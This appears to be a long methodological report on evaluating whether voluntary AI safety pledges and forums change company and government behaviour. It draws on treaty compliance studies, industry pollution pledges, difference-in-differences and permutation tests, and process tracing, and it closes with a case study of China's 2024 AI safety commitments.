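Many of the arms agreements that the United States had made since 1945 were shallow by this standard. An interim agreement with the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers at about its existing level. A later one, SALT II, allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the environmental treaty that required them.

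Downs and colleagues also used a mathematical model to show why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. In their example, two countries each charge tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If both cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to keep either from cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

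One exception is the START treaty, which cut the nuclear missiles and bombers it covered by about 30% without any provision for enforcement. However, the collapse of the Soviet Union makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty. Depth is also difficult to measure when a promise is meant to prevent backsliding, because those who keep it appear to change nothing.

### Did the IMF's rules constrain governments or screen them?

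The best-known dispute about selection concerns a promise of that kind. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can promise, under Article VIII of its founding treaty, not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports, interest and other everyday transactions. The promise is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF seldom punishes a country for breaking it.

Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that the promise works through reputation, because investors and traders notice when a government breaks a legal commitment. Simmons tested this on 133 countries, observed for an average of 20 years each, using logit regression, which estimates how factors change the probability of a yes-or-no event. In one version, the factors included economic growth, trade shocks, IMF loans and the time since the country last restricted payments. A typical country that had not made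 the promise had an 87% probability of restricting payments in a given year, compared with 69% for an otherwise identical country that had made it.

That effect of 18 percentage points varied over time. It peaked at about 27 points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared after six years, when few countries brought restrictions back, whether or not they had signed.

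#### Restrictions that fell before countries signed

Von Stein used the same data to look at what countries did before they signed. The share that restricted payments fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before signing. During those years, after adjusting for economic conditions, countries that were about to sign behaved much like countries that already had. This is to be expected, because IMF staff usually urged countries to remove their restrictions before signing.

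Simmons had controlled for economic conditions, but no dataset records how determined a finance minister is to open the economy. To allow for such hidden factors, von Stein used a *selection model*. In simplified form, it has two rules:

a country signs if (measured factors) + u > 0

a country restricts payments if (other measured factors) + e > 0

The terms u and e stand for everything the researcher cannot measure. If they are unrelated, hidden factors do not bias an ordinary regression. But if determined ministers are more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments, u and e are negatively correlated, and the regression's estimate of the treaty's effect also includes the effect of the ministers' determination.

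von Stein estimated a correlation of −0.53 for signatories. The estimate for non-signatories was −0.34, which could have been due to chance. After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after lifting restrictions, and had almost no effect after that. Selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the effect found by the ordinary method. von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly *screens* governments, by admitting those already likely to comply, and does little to *constrain* them afterwards.

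#### Matching countries that signed with countries that did not

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both affect which governments sign and change what they do afterwards. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the same consequences will discourage them from breaking it when conditions change. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that some of the improvement before signing could be an effect of the treaty, because a government may remove restrictions to prepare for signing.

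Their statistical objections were more damaging. Von Stein's model included a variable that was nonzero only in the years after a country had signed. It therefore predicted signing perfectly in those years, which makes the estimates from this type of model unreliable. Simmons and Hopkins also reran the model with both correlations set to zero, which removes the correction for selection. The effect one year after a country's last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points, so most of the difference from the 2000 result came from other choices, such as how each model accounted for time.

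Simmons and Hopkins preferred *matching*, which compares each signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar history. They divided the data into six-year periods. In 66 of these, a country signed in the fifth year, and another 1,634 were available for comparison. They matched periods exactly on how often the country had restricted payments in the first four years, and also on a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a country with given characteristics would sign. To capture a government's determination, they included in the score the country's openness to foreign capital, membership of the world trade system and level of democracy.

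In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than matched non-signatories, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points. Matching can't remove differences that nobody has measured, such as having a determined minister, and these could still explain some of the gap. Simmons and Hopkins also found suitable matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signings, depending on how they filled gaps in the data, so the result may not apply to the other signings.

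The two sides' results are closer than their conclusions. Both found an effect in the early years, and von Stein's estimate of 13 points is well within the range that Simmons and Hopkins reported, although the estimates use different starting points. Signing seems to have had some constraining effect, but its size is uncertain. In a later review, Simmons called the available methods for dealing with selection "highly imperfect" and cited both 2005 papers.

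The four years before signing may be the most useful part of the dispute for AI pledges. If companies improve shortly before they sign, an evaluator should find out whether the improvement began before or after anyone proposed the pledge. Only an improvement that began after the proposal could be an effect of the pledge, as the safety policies that companies published just before Bletchley might be.

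#### Evidence from many treaties

A finance treaty may be more likely than most to achieve its aims. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, security and other subjects mostly did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to help.

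The review's broad conclusion is open to objections. An average over treaties with very different aims is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them, and any selection bias in the underlying studies carries over to the review. Researchers have also studied only a small fraction of the world's treaties. Still, the results give little reason to assume that a voluntary AI pledge without enforcement will work.

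### Pledges by polluting companies

Industry pledges are a closer comparison for AI companies. Pollution is unusually easy to study because American factories must report their toxic emissions whether or not they have signed a pledge. In 1989 the main trade association of the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. The industry's reputation had been badly damaged, above all by the 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

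King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how toxic it was, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry:

relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

Companies with higher relative emissions were more likely to be members, so selection worked in the opposite direction from the IMF case. Comparing emission levels alone would have made the programme look harmful. King and Lenox therefore studied how fast companies improved, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. When they compared each company only with itself at other times, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but that test could detect an effect only from the few companies that joined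 or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that there was no sign that membership improved companies' emissions.

The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so an evaluator who looked only at totals would have judged the programme more favourably. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their earlier rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to companies outside it. If so, it reduced non-members' pollution, and a comparison of members with non-members would count that reduction against the programme.

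The association later moved towards having third parties check compliance. In the Tuck School of Business article *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, one of the researchers says that a federal report credited their work with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

#### Credit for cuts made before the pledge

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran another voluntary programme, called 33/50, from 1991 to 1995. It asked companies to help cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies joined, and the agency announced that the country had reached the 50% target a year early.

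The agency measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme began. Suppose a factory released 100 tonnes in 1988, 80 tonnes in 1991, when its owner joined, and 60 tonnes in 1995. Its releases fell by 40% from 1988 to 1995, but they fell more slowly after its owner joined, by five tonnes a year instead of about 6.7. If the earlier trend had continued, the factory would have released about 53 tonnes in 1995.

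Researchers disagree about how much the programme added. EPA (2016) describes a 1999 study in which participants cut toxic emissions by more than non-participants. Re-examinations published in 2007 and 2011 found little evidence of this, and noted that participants received credit for earlier cuts. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the 2007 paper argued that the effect vanished once the analysis included time effects, which adjust for whatever happened to all companies in a given year, such as a recession or a new law. Without these adjustments, a general decline in pollution can look like an effect of the programme.

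*Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) instead compared 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined. Facilities that had also made their own commitments to the agency did not cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by more than those that had not. This comparison removes many differences between companies, but it would show no effect if a parent company's pledge led it to clean up all its facilities.

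Other results are more favourable. Vidovic and Khanna mention a 2009 study that also included facilities whose parent companies had not joined, and in which participation was associated with lower releases. In *Inducing Pollution Prevention Adoption* (2017), participants were 38% more likely to adopt practices that prevent pollution. Participants that adopted them cut their releases by 52% compared with facilities that neither joined nor adopted the practices. That gap combines the effects of joining and of the practices, so not all of it should be credited to the pledge.

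### Difference-in-differences

An evaluator can apply the method from the Melbourne conference study to a pledge, by subtracting the other companies' gain from the signatories' gain.

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator scores eight AI companies from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they test their models. Three sign a pledge, and their average score rises from 40 to 60 over the next year. The average for the other five rises from 30 to 42.

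effect = (60 − 40) − (42 − 30) = 20 − 12 = 8 points

The 18-point gap in final scores includes the 10-point lead that signatories already had. The signatories' 20-point rise, taken alone, does not account for the improvement among non-signatories.

The eight-point estimate is correct if signatories would also have gained 12 points without the pledge. Researchers call this the *parallel trends* assumption. To check it, the evaluator needs at least one earlier reading. Suppose that in the year before the pledge, the future signatories gained 15 points and the others gained ten. If signatories would have kept gaining five points more than the others, they would have gained 17 points without the pledge, so the pledge added only three.

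Spillover has the opposite effect. If the other companies gained four of their 12 points by copying some of the signatories' new tests, they would have gained only eight without the pledge. If signatories would also have gained eight without it, the pledge added 12 points to their scores. The simple estimate misses four of those points and the four-point benefit to the companies that did not sign.

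| What else was happening | Signatories' gain without the pledge | Effect on signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 8 |
| Signatories were already improving 5 points a year faster | 17 | 3 |
| The pledge added 4 points to the others' scores | 8 | 12 |
| Both | 13 | 7 |

All four rows are consistent with the same scores before and after the pledge. A measurement from an earlier date helps to identify a difference in trend, but it can mislead if companies had already begun preparing to sign. To look for spillover, the evaluator can ask non-signatories why they changed their tests, and check whether customers or regulators began to demand what the pledge required. An extreme case of spillover is a law that copies the pledge, which may bring every company up to the same standard. The difference between signatories and non-signatories would then shrink even though the pledge was having its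 largest effect.

### Permutation tests with only a few companies

Even with parallel trends and no spillover, eight points could be due to chance. The usual formulas for statistical significance are often unreliable with so few companies. A *permutation test* instead calculates how often a difference this large would appear if the label "signatory" had been assigned at random.

There are 8! ÷ (3! × 5!) = 56 ways to choose three companies from eight. The evaluator works out the difference in average gains for each of these groupings, then counts how many are at least as large as the real one. Suppose the three signatories gained 26, 21 and 13 points, and the others gained 18, 14, 12, 10 and 6. Three of the 56 groupings give a difference of eight points or more, including the real one:

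p = 3 ÷ 56 ≈ 0.054

This just misses the usual 5% threshold. If the evaluator also counts equally large differences in the other direction, there are six such groupings and p is about 0.11. A small change in scoring could bring the one-sided p-value below the threshold. If the company that gained 14 points had gained 12, only two groupings would be at least as favourable to the pledge as the real one, and the one-sided p-value would fall to 0.036.

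However large the effect, the p-value can't be lower than 1 ÷ 56, or about 0.018, because the real grouping is one of the 56 possible groupings. With two signatories among five companies, there are only ten possible groupings, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.1 and the result can't reach the 5% threshold.

Counting models instead of companies does not give the evaluator more independent evidence. If each of the eight companies releases five models, there are 40 models to compare, but the same managers and testing team are responsible for all five of a company's models. The evaluator should therefore still assign the label by company, which leaves 56 groupings.

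A low p-value doesn't rule out selection. The test assumes that every company is equally likely to sign, but keen companies are more likely to. It can show that a gap would be unusual if companies were labelled as signatories at random, but not that the pledge caused the gap.

### Laws and incidents that arrive at the same time

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of an outside event only if the event affects both groups equally. A new law may apply only to the largest developers, and a lawsuit over a hacking incident may affect the company being sued much more than its competitors. If the companies most affected are also the ones that signed the pledge, the effect of the law or lawsuit will look like an effect of the pledge.

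One remedy is to add a practice that the law covers but the pledge does not. Suppose a law requires large companies to improve both their model testing and their protection of users' data, while the pledge mentions only testing. Signatories gain 20 points on testing and 14 on data protection, and the other companies gain 12 and 10. The evaluator subtracts the gain in data protection from the gain in testing for each group, then compares the results:

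effect = (20 − 14) − (12 − 10) = 4 points

This *triple difference* lowers the estimate from eight to four. It assumes that, without the pledge, signatories would have improved more than non-signatories by the same amount on both practices. The estimate will be too high if signatories moved staff from data protection to testing to keep their promise, so the evaluator should check whether their data protection got worse.

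An incident at one company is easier to examine because the evaluator can repeat the calculation without that company and report both results. If the effect disappears, the pledge may have contributed little to it.

### Comparisons that remain usable

When most large companies sign an agreement, few are left to compare them with. The White House accord of September 2026 had six signatories, and the most obvious comparisons are Microsoft and Amazon. There are 28 ways to choose six companies from eight, so if all six signatories completed an outside assessment and neither of the others did, the p-value would be 1 ÷ 28, or about 0.036. If one signatory also failed to complete its assessment, the p-value would rise to 3 ÷ 28, or about 0.11.

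Microsoft is also an imperfect comparison, because it had agreed in May to let a US government centre evaluate its models and it signed the Dumfries House Principles in December. Chinese developers did not sign the White House accord, but they face different laws and customers, so there is little reason to expect their practices to follow the same trend as the signatories'.

Comparing practices within each company is probably more useful than comparing signatories with non-signatories. An evaluator could check whether signatories improved more on the practices named in the accord than on similar ones it omits. This works even if every company signs, but it requires a baseline for both sets of practices and assumes that both would have improved at similar rates without the accord.

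Hosts could create better comparisons by inviting companies in stages. The EPA invited the 600 companies with the highest releases to join 33/50 in March 1991, another 5,000 that summer and 2,500 more over the next three years. The summer group was invited too soon to make a good comparison group, but companies invited a year or two later could have been one until their own invitations arrived. Because the agency began with the worst polluters, an evaluator would still have to compare changes in releases rather than their levels. The host of an AI pledge could pick some of the smaller developers at random and invite them a year after the others.

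Matching is more practical for governments than for AI companies because there are more governments to compare. An evaluator could compare each government that signs a declaration with one that did not sign but had a similar record on AI over the previous few years. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025, although both already had institutes that tested AI models. Comparing testing in countries that signed and countries that refused, without accounting for their earlier records, could therefore make the declaration look harmful.

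The outcome must also be something many governments could plausibly do, such as funding a testing institute or requiring companies to report incidents. Few governments have a leading AI developer to regulate, so comparing how governments treat these developers would provide almost as few cases as comparing the developers themselves.

Spillover between governments is likely too. Simmons found that countries were much more likely to break their promise to the IMF if others in their region restricted payments, after allowing for economic conditions. If governments also copy their neighbours on AI, a country next to a signatory is a poor guide to what would have happened without the declaration. A more distant country is less likely to have copied the signatory, but it may differ in more ways that affect its policy. The evaluator can try both kinds of match, and should trust the findings less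 if the results differ widely.

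## Tracing a particular decision back to a forum

An evaluator who wants to know why one company changed one policy has no groups to compare, so they must look at the order of events and the records people left. Social scientists call this *process tracing*. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes it as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence, which helps to tell one explanation from another. Collier teaches the method with a Sherlock Holmes story, treating the suspects as hypotheses and the clues as evidence.

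### Listing the traces each explanation would leave

Suppose Fernhill, the invented AI company, sends its head of safety to a private workshop in March. In July it doubles the time government testers get with each new model, from 10 days to 20. The organisers claim credit, saying the head of safety took home the testers' list of tests they had dropped for lack of time and used it to persuade Fernhill's executives. But Fernhill's largest customer, a bank, had also been asking about testing, and legislators had published a draft law on access.

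Before searching for evidence, the evaluator writes down each step of the claimed path from the forum to the decision, does the same for rival explanations, and lists the traces each step would leave. Someone who searches first will find documents that fit the organisers' account and may not notice that they fit the rival explanations equally well.

| Explanation | Traces to expect |
|---|---|
| Workshop | The testers' list in Fernhill's files; a request to executives that uses it; the dropped tests restored first |
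| Bank | Letters or draft contracts that mention testing; sales staff at the meeting that approved the change |
| Draft law | Legal advice on the bill; terms of access that match its wording |

Details of the decision can be evidence too. Wang (2026), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, proposes treating the features of an outcome as things to expect if the supposed cause was at work. If Fernhill reserves the ten extra days for tests on the testers' list, the workshop is more likely to have influenced the decision. Granting the days only for models above a size named in the bill would suggest the law's influence instead.

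The search should cover records from the day Fernhill first heard about the workshop onward, and should be as thorough for the bank and the bill as for the workshop. Organisers will usually share their files willingly, but a bank has no reason to help.

### The four standard tests

Collier sorts traces by whether they must exist if the claim is true and whether finding them would be enough to accept it. Together, the answers define four tests, shown here for the claim that the workshop led to longer access.

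| Test | Must exist? | Enough to accept? | Example at Fernhill | If the evaluator finds it | If the evaluator does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The head of safety praised the workshop in a blog post | Claim slightly stronger | Claim slightly weaker |
| Hoop | Yes | No | Someone at Fernhill saw the testers' list before the decision | Claim survives | Claim eliminated |
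| Smoking gun | No | Yes | A request for 20 days names the testers' list as its reason | Claim confirmed | Claim somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | Executives must record every reason for a change in access, and they recorded only the list | Claim confirmed, rivals eliminated | Claim eliminated |

Doubly decisive evidence is rare, though several weaker tests together can sometimes be as conclusive. The type of test a piece of evidence provides also depends on the evaluator's assumptions. In the Holmes story, as Collier explains, one suspect seems too timid to have committed a savage murder. A reader who thinks a timid man would never do it can rule him out, but a reader who thinks it merely unlikely has only straw-in-the-wind evidence of his innocence.

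Dates raise the same difficulty for forums, because preparing for a forum can influence a decision before the forum meets. If Fernhill's executives approved the extra days in February, the claim that the March workshop led to the approval would seem to fail a hoop test. But if the testers had sent out their list with the invitations in January, preparing for the workshop could still have caused the decision.

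### Weighing the traces with Bayes' rule

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, argue that sorting evidence into named tests is unnecessary, because evidence differs in degree and not in type. They would rather ask how likely each trace is under each explanation, and update the odds:

odds after = odds before × P(trace | workshop) ÷ P(trace | rival)

The table applies this to Fernhill, with invented percentages. It assumes that exactly one of the three explanations is true.

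| | Workshop | Bank | Draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the search | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the decision comes after the workshop | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of finding a request that cites the testers' list | 40% | 4% | 8% |
| Chance that the head of safety credits the workshop when asked | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Probability after finding all three | 83% | 6% | 11% |

To get the last row, the evaluator multiplies the numbers in each column and divides by the total for all three columns. The workshop's product is 0.2 × 1 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072, the bank's is 0.0048 and the law's is 0.0096, so:

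P(workshop | all three traces) = 0.072 ÷ 0.0864 ≈ 83%

The bank and the law need separate columns because the same document can be more surprising under one explanation than the other. Fernhill's lawyers might have borrowed the testers' list to show why the company should prepare for the bill, while the bank's staff had probably never seen it. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a glove found at a murder scene. It is strong evidence against its owner if the only other suspect is a stranger, but weak if the other suspect is a bitter former spouse who could have planted it.

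The 60% in the interview row allows for the possibility that the interviewee was being polite. Fairfield and Charman advise treating testimony as evidence that a person said something, without assuming that what they said is true. In their example, a president's adviser says that a public appeal persuaded legislators to pass a reform. The adviser might well say the same thing if the government had bribed the legislators.

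The request looks like a smoking gun, but it is only ten times as likely under the workshop explanation as under the bank, and five times as likely as under the law. Fairfield and Charman measure such ratios in decibels, as engineers do with sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ (ratio of likelihoods)

That gives the request a weight of 10 decibels against the bank and 7 against the law. They suggest that decisive evidence should have a weight of about 30 decibels, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 to 1. The political scientist Andrew Bennett gives an example of a smoking gun with likelihoods of 20% and 5%, which is a weight of only 6 decibels.

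The result also depends on the evaluator's starting percentages. A sceptic who gave the workshop a 5% chance, and split the rest equally between the rival explanations, would end at 51% instead of 83%. Fairfield and Charman accept that such numbers are partly arbitrary, and think they are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. If the organisers and the sceptic both write down their percentages, they may find that they agree about the interview and differ only about how often lawyers borrow testers' lists.

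#### Five accounts from one source

Suppose five colleagues of the head of safety also credit the workshop. If each account were independent and had the same likelihoods as hers, the workshop's probability would rise from 83% to 97%. But if all five learned the story from her at a staff meeting, they would repeat it whether or not it was true, so the probability should stay at about 83%.

The correct calculation takes account of what the evaluator already knows. For two traces A and B and an explanation H:

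P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H)

If A is the head of safety's account and B is the account of a colleague who heard it from her, the last term is close to 100% under every explanation, so B adds nothing. Such links between accounts can be hard to spot. In Fairfield and Charman's example, a researcher interviews an informant in December and later finds the same story in a newspaper from May. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it. An evaluator should therefore ask every witness how they know, and look for at least one who had no contact with the others.

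#### When a missing document matters

The evaluator might also search for the request and not find it. How much this matters depends on how likely the search was to find the request if the workshop explanation were true. In the example, the timing alone leaves each of the three explanations at 33%. If the evaluator can search all of Fernhill's files, not finding the request lowers the probability of the workshop explanation to 24%. If Fernhill releases only a tenth of its files, chosen without regard to their contents, the probability stays at about 33%. If Fernhill required staff to name their sources in every request, a full search would have had a 90% chance of finding the request, and not finding it would lower the probability to 5%.

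Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, recommend working out how the people involved decided whether to leave traces. Someone who attended a meeting under the Chatham House rule may write "testers tell us" and leave out the meeting. A company facing a lawsuit may prefer to discuss its safety tests by telephone rather than in writing. TASO's *Process tracing*, a briefing for higher education evaluators, distinguishes unavailable evidence, which limits confidence in an explanation, from evidence that contradicts it.

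### Contribution analysis, outcome harvesting and elimination

Evaluators of advocacy campaigns often use less formal methods. One is *contribution analysis*, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed to assess whether a programme made a difference alongside other causes. The evaluator sets out the question and a theory of change, gathers the existing evidence for each step in the theory, and writes a "contribution story". Critics then look for weak points in the story, and the evaluator collects more evidence on those and revises it.

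*Outcome harvesting*, developed by Ricardo Wilson-Grau and colleagues, starts with observed changes and works back to whether the forum contributed. The evaluator collects reports of changes in what people or organisations do, and writes a short description of who changed, what they did differently, when, and how the forum may have contributed. Organisers help make the descriptions precise. The evaluator then asks informed outsiders whether they agree, and analyses the confirmed outcomes together.

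A third approach, which the philosopher Michael Scriven promoted, is to eliminate rival causes. The evaluator lists every possible cause of the change and the evidence each would leave, then rules out the causes whose evidence is missing.

| Method | Best use | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | A forum with a clear plan and several other causes at work | Repeated rounds of interviews and documents | A convincing story can survive without a strict test |
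| Outcome harvesting | A workshop whose effects nobody could predict | Finding outsiders to confirm each change | It starts from apparent successes, so attendees who changed nothing disappear |
| Elimination | A single decision with a short list of possible causes | Access to evidence about every rival | The true cause may not be on the list, or several may have acted together |

The methods can also be combined. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, recommend starting with a contribution story and then applying process-tracing tests to its steps. They aim to increase confidence that a programme had an effect, not to measure the size of the effect. For a closed AI workshop, it would make sense to harvest outcomes first, since the organisers can't know in advance what attendees will do, and then use full process tracing only for the two or three most important claims.

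#### A health campaign in Ghana

*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) combines these ideas in a method called *contribution tracing*. Befani and Stedman-Bryce objected that evaluators had little guidance on which data to collect or how strongly the data supported a claim. Their example is an evaluation of an Oxfam-supported campaign for universal health care in Ghana. The campaign had argued that official figures greatly overstated how many people the national health insurance scheme covered, and the scheme's managers later changed their counting method and published a lower figure. The evaluation found that the campaign had contributed to the revision.

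That change was much smaller than the campaign's goal of free health care for everyone. It was also easier to trace, because the campaigners had criticised a particular number and the managers then changed it.

Evaluators have since traced several other attempts to influence policy. Punton and Welle's *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* examines the Ghanaian case and an index meant to make Tanzania's government do more about hunger. *Process Tracing as a Practical Evaluation Method* draws lessons from six evaluations, including one of support for the Least Developed Countries Group, a bloc in the UN climate talks. Barbara Befani, who helped develop contribution tracing, recalls in a 2021 report for the Swedish aid research group EBA that an evaluation of policy influence led to work on describing ranges of confidence in words. Such labels may suit a ministry better than "83%", which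 can look more precise than it is.

### The safety commitments of 17 Chinese companies

In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, the China AI Industry Alliance (2024) announced that 17 companies had signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They included Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, which had been the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds that the similar promises and "sometimes identical language" give good reason to believe that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text. If so, the summit also influenced 16 companies that had not signed its commitments.

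#### Comparing the texts

An evaluator compares two documents clause by clause, sets aside stock phrases, and checks whether the remaining matches also appear in older documents. The same procedure works for laws that may have drawn on the Seoul commitments. The table compares the Chinese text with the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its last column refers to the promises American companies made to the White House in 2023.

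| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | In the White House promises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By experts, before a model's release or update | Yes |
| Public reporting | Capabilities, limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses | Capabilities, applicable fields, limitations | Yes |
| Benefits to society | Help with the world's greatest challenges | Help with society's most pressing challenges | Yes |
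| Managing risk | Across the AI lifecycle, with assigned roles | Across the lifecycle, with a named leader and team | In part |
| Thresholds | Levels of intolerable risk, with examples | "Realistic" risk baselines, left undefined | No |
| Models too risky to release | Do not develop or deploy them | Nothing | No |
| Data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights | Detect poisoned data, encrypt user data, test infrastructure | Model weights only |

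The closest matches are weaker evidence of Seoul's influence than they look, because all eight White House promises reappear in the Seoul text, in the same order, as a list of "current best practices". The Chinese drafters could therefore have written the first three rows by adapting the American list, without seeing the Seoul text. The thresholds and the promise to hold back dangerous models were new at Seoul, and these are faint or missing in the Chinese text. Singer notes this difference and suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it welcomed AI. That would explain why drafters who used the Seoul text left them out, but the omission would also be expected if the drafters had used a different source.

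Translation can also mislead. An updated version from July 2025, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), has Chinese and English texts side by side. In the English, companies recognise that such commitments help to earn the trust of "the international community", but the Chinese phrase, 社会信任, means the trust of society. The English also describes the challenges companies address as "pressing", an adjective missing from the Chinese. Someone who read only the English would think the document a little closer to the Seoul commitments, and more concerned with foreign opinion, than it is. The match on capabilities, applicable fields and limitations is present in the Chinese too.

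The best textual evidence of copying is a peculiarity that two writers are unlikely to invent independently, such as an odd term, an unusual order or a repeated mistake. None is obvious here. Comparing texts can also miss influence, because drafters may take an idea and express it in their own words.

#### Rival explanations

The claim for Seoul passes two hoop tests. The Chinese text came later, and people close to it had the chance to learn about the summit. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies beforehand. The head of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, spoke at the summit.

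In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI, which had both signed the Chinese text, were joining the Seoul list. This is only weak evidence of a link between the two pledges. The companies may have seen them as related, but they might equally have wanted something to announce at the Paris summit the following week.

Domestic policy is a serious alternative explanation for the pledge. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) explains that, under rules from July 2023, developers of public chatbots must register them, pass a safety assessment and give regulators access before release. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024. In July of that year, a major Communist Party meeting called for systems to oversee AI safety, and in September a national standards committee published a framework that covered misuse and loss of control. Working groups of the same industry alliance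 had also already helped produce a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer writes that their recommendations became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

Companies may also have signed to reassure customers, especially abroad. This explanation fits DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models have many foreign users, better than it fits China Mobile and a subsidiary of China Telecom, which also signed. China Mobile and China Telecom are state-owned, and the industry ministry that regulates them also guides the alliance, so they seem more likely to have taken part because officials asked them to.

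| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Seoul summit | A first draft from after May 2024, with the Seoul text in the drafters' files; early drafts with thresholds that someone later removed |
| Shared source | Notes that cite the White House promises or the G7 code of conduct; a similar draft from before May 2024 |
| Domestic regulation | A request from the ministry after the July meeting; clauses that match the standards committee's documents |
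| Market reputation | Companies that asked for a pledge they could show customers, and soon used it in bids for contracts |

Based on the public evidence, the drafters probably knew the Seoul text and may have used it. It is much less certain that the summit was necessary for a Chinese pledge, because domestic causes seem sufficient to produce one. The summit may have affected the pledge's timing or some of its contents. Dated drafts would be the most useful evidence. Before mentioning Seoul, an interviewer could ask the alliance's staff when they wrote the first draft.

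Copying a document word for word would still not be a change in practice. When the organisers updated the commitments in July 2025, five more companies had signed and a new website listed 43 ways of carrying them out. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes these methods as "relatively generic". *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) notes that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. A reader commented under the article that this round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had already disclosed how they carried out the first. To trace the pledge further, an evaluator would need to find a test or a safety team that a company introduced because of the pledge and that the registration rules did not already require.

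### When several people claim the credit

The British and Korean hosts could cite the Chinese commitments as a success of their summit. The alliance could call them its own work, the companies could present them as voluntary leadership, and groups that had argued for such pledges could tell their donors that persuasion works. These claims can all be true at once. In a 2019 addendum to the article, Collier draws on political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against another.

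When a decision has several causes, their separate effects may not add up to 100%. Suppose a company publishes its test results only because a host invited it to a summit, campaigners drew attention to its secrecy, and a customer asked to see the results. If all three were necessary, removing any one would have prevented publication, so each can accurately claim an effect of 100%, and the claims add up to 300%. If any one would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so the three effects add up to zero.

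The *Shapley value*, a formula from game theory, gives causes shares that always add up to 100%. The calculation adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three causes). Each cause's share is the proportion of orders in which adding it changes the decision.

| What the decision required | Effect of removing host / campaigners / customer | Total | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
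| All three | 100% / 100% / 100% | 300% | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| The host and at least one of the others | 100% / 0% / 0% | 100% | 67% / 17% / 17% |
| Any one of them | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% | 33% / 33% / 33% |

The shares divide credit by convention and don't measure what each cause did. They are identical in the first and last rows, although the host was indispensable in one case and made no difference in the other. A government deciding whether to hold the summit needs to know what would change without the host, given what campaigners and customers will do anyway.

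Funders who each rely on that figure can still overspend together. If published test results are worth $600,000 and all three causes are necessary, three funders might each pay $500,000 for a different cause, thinking it a good deal, and spend $1.5 million in total. They can avoid this by sharing their plans beforehand and comparing the total cost with a single estimate of the benefit.

A report on a forum is clearer if it describes how the causes combined than if it gives a percentage: "Fernhill extended access because the testers' list gave its staff a reason and the draft law gave its executives a deadline. Neither would have been enough alone." An evaluator can then say which half of the explanation is supported by a document and which depends on one person's memory.

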